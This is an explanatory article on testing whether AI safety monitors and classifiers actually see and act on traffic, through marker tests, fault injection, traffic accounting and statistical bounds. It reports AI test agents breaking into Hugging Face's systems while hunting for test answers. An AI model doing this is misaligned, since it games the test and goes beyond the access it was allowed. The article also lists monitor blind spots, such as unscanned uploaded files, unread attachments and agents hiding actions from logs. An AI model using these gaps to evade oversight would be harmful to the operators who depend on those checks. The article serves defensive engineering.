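Where the marker is placed matters more than how it is worded. Suppose an email assistant has just gained the ability to read attachments. If an engineer puts the marker in both the body of an email and its attachment, the test will pass even if the monitor never opens attachments, because the monitor will find the marker in the body. If the marker is only in the attachment, a monitor that never opens attachments will fail the test.

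The two checks together also show where to look for the fault:

| Did the monitor receive the marker? | Did the action follow? | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The evidence got lost on the way to the monitor |
| Yes | No | The monitor missed the marker, or its finding got lost on the way to the decision |
| Yes | Yes | This path works |
| No | Yes | Something else stopped the message |

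The last row can look like a success. *IACDM* (2026), for example, describes a method for programming with AI agents in which a gate lets an agent continue only after the project's tests have passed. During a trial, the gate blocked four projects whose tests had passed, because it couldn't read their output. The method therefore requires every such gate to report what it observed, so that people can tell a refusal from a malfunction. An engineer can also send the same message without the marker. If the monitor blocks that too, it isn't reacting to the marker.

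Liao compared the full test with simpler ones on five of the cases. Ordinary tests of whether the application worked passed in all five, despite the faults. Checking that the monitor had received the evidence was not enough in two cases, including the NeMo case, because the fault occurred after the evidence arrived.

### How common the fault is

The study shows that this fault exists in many kinds of software, but not how common it is. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. The cases also came from public repairs, so the sample is missing faults nobody has noticed. Liao excluded versions that crashed or failed closed, so the 18 cases don't show how often monitors fail in those ways.

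A random batch of 55 code changes contained no confirmed case. Liao later searched 300 recent proposed changes, and 27 matched the search terms. Of those 27, one was a further case and three were still under investigation. These counts don't give a failure rate either, because the search would have missed any fault described in other words.

Liao acknowledges that none of the cases shows a software update breaking a monitor that used to work. Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair, not with an earlier version that worked. Eight of the cases involve new kinds of input that the monitor may never have covered. An operator should still repeat the marker test after each update, since it will find the fault whether or not the update caused it.

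An update can narrow a monitor's coverage, as one documented change shows. The software company API7 makes AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between a company's applications and the AI models they use. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, earlier versions happened to check the model's written reasoning on some routes, but newer ones don't. If a forbidden term appears only in the reasoning, a rule that used to block the response now lets it through. API7 made this change deliberately and tells its customers about it, but an operator who hasn't read the notice could easily assume that the rule still covers the reasoning.

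### Routes without a monitor

The same gateway never checks files that users upload or download through its file routes, so a filter that blocks a forbidden phrase in a chat message won't block it in an uploaded file. Setting the filter to fail closed makes no difference, because there is no check to fail. The usage record for the file leaves the fields for filter results empty. API7 warns that an empty field doesn't confirm that a check took place, and advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

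Other gaps depend on the operator's settings. In AISIX, a filter checks only the traffic it is attached to, and AISIX allows a filter to be attached to nothing. If an administrator deletes the last thing a filter was attached to, the filter stays on the list but checks nothing. The dashboard then marks it "Not attached", and the gateway logs one warning.

A filter attached to the right model can also miss some of that model's traffic. For example, an operator might attach a filter to one model and later add that model to a group of models that share requests. The filter would then check requests addressed to the model but not those addressed to the group, even when the gateway sends them to the same model.

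A much larger gap occurred at Anthropic, which runs classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

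Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had written on these platforms. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the models. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Claude Sonnet 5 missed few harmful conversations, since staff appear to have read only transcripts it had marked.

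Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks it makes other unknown gaps more likely. Its report describes at least one other gap, in a passage that thezvi (2026) quotes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the company's training data were misconfigured and removed nothing for several generations of models "without anyone noticing".

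A marker sent from a real contractor's account could have exposed the missing classifiers within minutes. The account would have had to be a contractor's because an engineer's account or a separate test system might have had different flags.

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers. OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they didn't run on this test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the monitors had mostly covered internal programming work rather than research.

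OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitor after the incident, so the estimate is for a case it already knew about. Anthropic has also widened its coverage since then and now reviews records from high-risk tests and most other kinds of internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

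### Findings that people don't act on

Sometimes a person sees a finding and nothing changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the test continued, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

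OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. This applies the principle of failing closed to people, because the lack of an answer becomes a reason to stop.

Findings can also be lost between the monitor and the reviewer. Anthropic's researchers read around 50 records of internal agent activity a week, so a second program removes likely false alarms before they see them. According to thezvi, this program cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the correct findings. Someone who tested only the first monitor would have thought that nearly all of these findings reached a person.

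GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* therefore recommends that companies report what share of artificial attack transcripts reaches human review, which extends the marker test to the whole process. It also asks them to report how much of their models' output they monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says developers don't currently disclose this for internal agents.

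### Breaking the monitor on purpose

The marker test checks a running monitor. To find out what happens when the monitor fails, engineers cause a failure deliberately, which they call fault injection. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing for engineers to wait for them in a live system.

If the monitor on an email assistant is meant to fail closed, an engineer can test this on a copy of the system with a mailbox of invented emails. The engineer switches off the monitor and asks the assistant to delete an email. The email should stay where it is, and somebody should receive an alert. The engineer then turns the monitor back on and repeats the marker test, in case the monitor has restarted in recording mode.

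The engineer should check the mailbox itself as well as the assistant's report and the log. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, describes silent failures in which an operation appears to succeed but leaves the system in an inconsistent state. Earlier experiments had detected these failures only by checking that state independently.

The next tests use broken data. The engineer can send the old French menu, a request without its closing bracket, or a file that is too large for the monitor. Damaging the monitor's answer is just as important. A stand-in for the monitor can return half a JSON object, or the verdict "review" to an application that recognises only "allow" and "block". *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can cause timeouts and malformed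 answers like these. The tool labels each one in the system's records so that nobody later mistakes it for a real fault. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) recommends saving the details of every failed test so that engineers can replay it after a repair.

The timing of a crash can also matter. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, includes a test that kills a process after it has saved its result but before it carries out the action. After restarting, the process could lose the action or perform it twice. The researchers ran ten scenarios and recorded one history for each. They note that the results show how the gate behaves in a given situation, not how often it fails.

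Some companies deliberately cause faults in live systems to test them, a practice called chaos engineering that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix. Switching off an AI monitor in a live service is harder to justify, because it either leaves real users' messages unchecked or stops the service. Sending a harmless marker does neither, so an operator can do it every few minutes. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

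### Comparing what the monitor and the model read

A monitor can pass all of these tests and still read some messages differently from the model. An operator can look for such differences by recording the text just before it enters the monitor and just before it enters the model, then comparing the two copies. The test messages should include both spellings of "café", a flag emoji, escape codes, a Persian verb with a non-joiner, and a message longer than the monitor's limit. If the monitor is designed to read a cleaned copy, the comparison program can ignore the expected changes and report the rest.

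An operator who uses another company's model can record what the application sends, but not what happens to the text afterward. The engineer can again use a marker, by putting a random word at the end of a long message and asking the model to repeat it. If the model repeats a word that is missing from the monitor's copy, the model received text that the monitor didn't. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the result is less informative, because the model may have received the word but failed to follow the request.

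### Accounting for every item

Tests cover chosen examples, while accounting covers all the traffic. Let *N* be the number of items received in a day, *A* the number the monitor allowed, *B* the number it blocked, and *V* the number without a verdict. Then

$$N = A + B + V$$

On a service that handles a million items a day, the monitor might allow 989,000, block 10,000 and give no verdict on the other 1,000. Each of those 1,000 items needs an explanation, even though they are only 0.1% of the total. If nearly all of them arrived during a ten-minute restart, the cause was probably an accident. If 600 came from one account, they might be part of an attack, or the customer might have a lot of old files.

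If the three numbers on the right add up to only 960,000, then 40,000 items are missing with no recorded error. They may have bypassed the monitor.

This works only if a different part of the system counts *N*. If the monitor counts the items it receives, any that never reach it are missing from both *N* and the results, so the totals still match. The model service is a better place to count, because it handles every item that could do harm there. At Anthropic, the number of contractor exchanges would have exceeded the number of classifier verdicts by an average of about 400,000 a day. Someone would still have had to investigate the difference, since the flag might have made it look like exempt internal traffic.

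When a check fails and the application fails closed, the item belongs under *V*, even though the user sees a block. API7's gateway labels such items "blocked" and gives the cause in a separate field, so an operator has to read both. Each check needs its own record, because a request can pass one check without a verdict and then be blocked by another.

Some losses don't appear in either field. For certain routes, API7's gateway replaces bytes it can't decode, checks what is left, and records no failure. The item counts as allowed even though part of it never reached the monitor.

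The counts would have balanced in the NeMo fault too, because the software recorded the reply as allowed. Finding that fault also requires comparing the number of forbidden patterns the detector found with the number of replies the software stopped because of them. In recording mode, the second number should be zero. In blocking mode, a difference means that some findings aren't reaching the blocking decision.

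The list of items to check may itself be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three security incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Records can also be lost before anyone searches them. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

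*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that the usual protections for logs don't help with this. They can show that nobody has altered an entry, but an entry that no program ever wrote leaves no gap. The paper instead adapts a method that biologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, two logs record the same agent independently. If one contains *n*₁ actions, the other *n*₂, and *m* actions appear in both, the estimated total is

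$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the two logs contain 900 and 800 actions, with 720 in common. Together they record 980 different actions, but the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

In the paper's main test, on a system that lost records by itself, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 300 runs, or 269 of 277 after the researchers excluded runs with integrity problems. When the chance of losing a record depended on the action, the range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. An agent that deliberately hides certain actions would create this dependence, so the method is better suited to accidental losses.

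### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an engineer picks 3,000 messages at random from a service's traffic, sends them through the monitor, and finds no failures. If each message has a chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

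The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

On a service with a million messages a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% still allows almost 1,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. By the same formula, finding no cases in Liao's random batch of 55 code changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

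The bound also applies only to messages like those in the sample. If one message in a million crashes the monitor because it combines an old encoding with an unusual file type, a random test of 3,000 messages has only a 0.3% chance of including one. But a sender who discovers the combination can crash the monitor with every message. Ordinary inputs likewise revealed none of the disagreements that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found between tool-call parsers.

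*Bounded Loops* (2026) measured how much a change of inputs can matter for gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. The researchers damaged finished work in 209 ways, and the gates wrongly accepted none of it. Using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above, they calculated that the rate of wrong acceptances was at most 1.8%. Then they left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in a way the original tests could not have covered. The gates wrongly accepted 14 of 60 pieces, or 23.3%. More tests of the original kind would have lowered the 1.8% limit without revealing any of those 14 errors.
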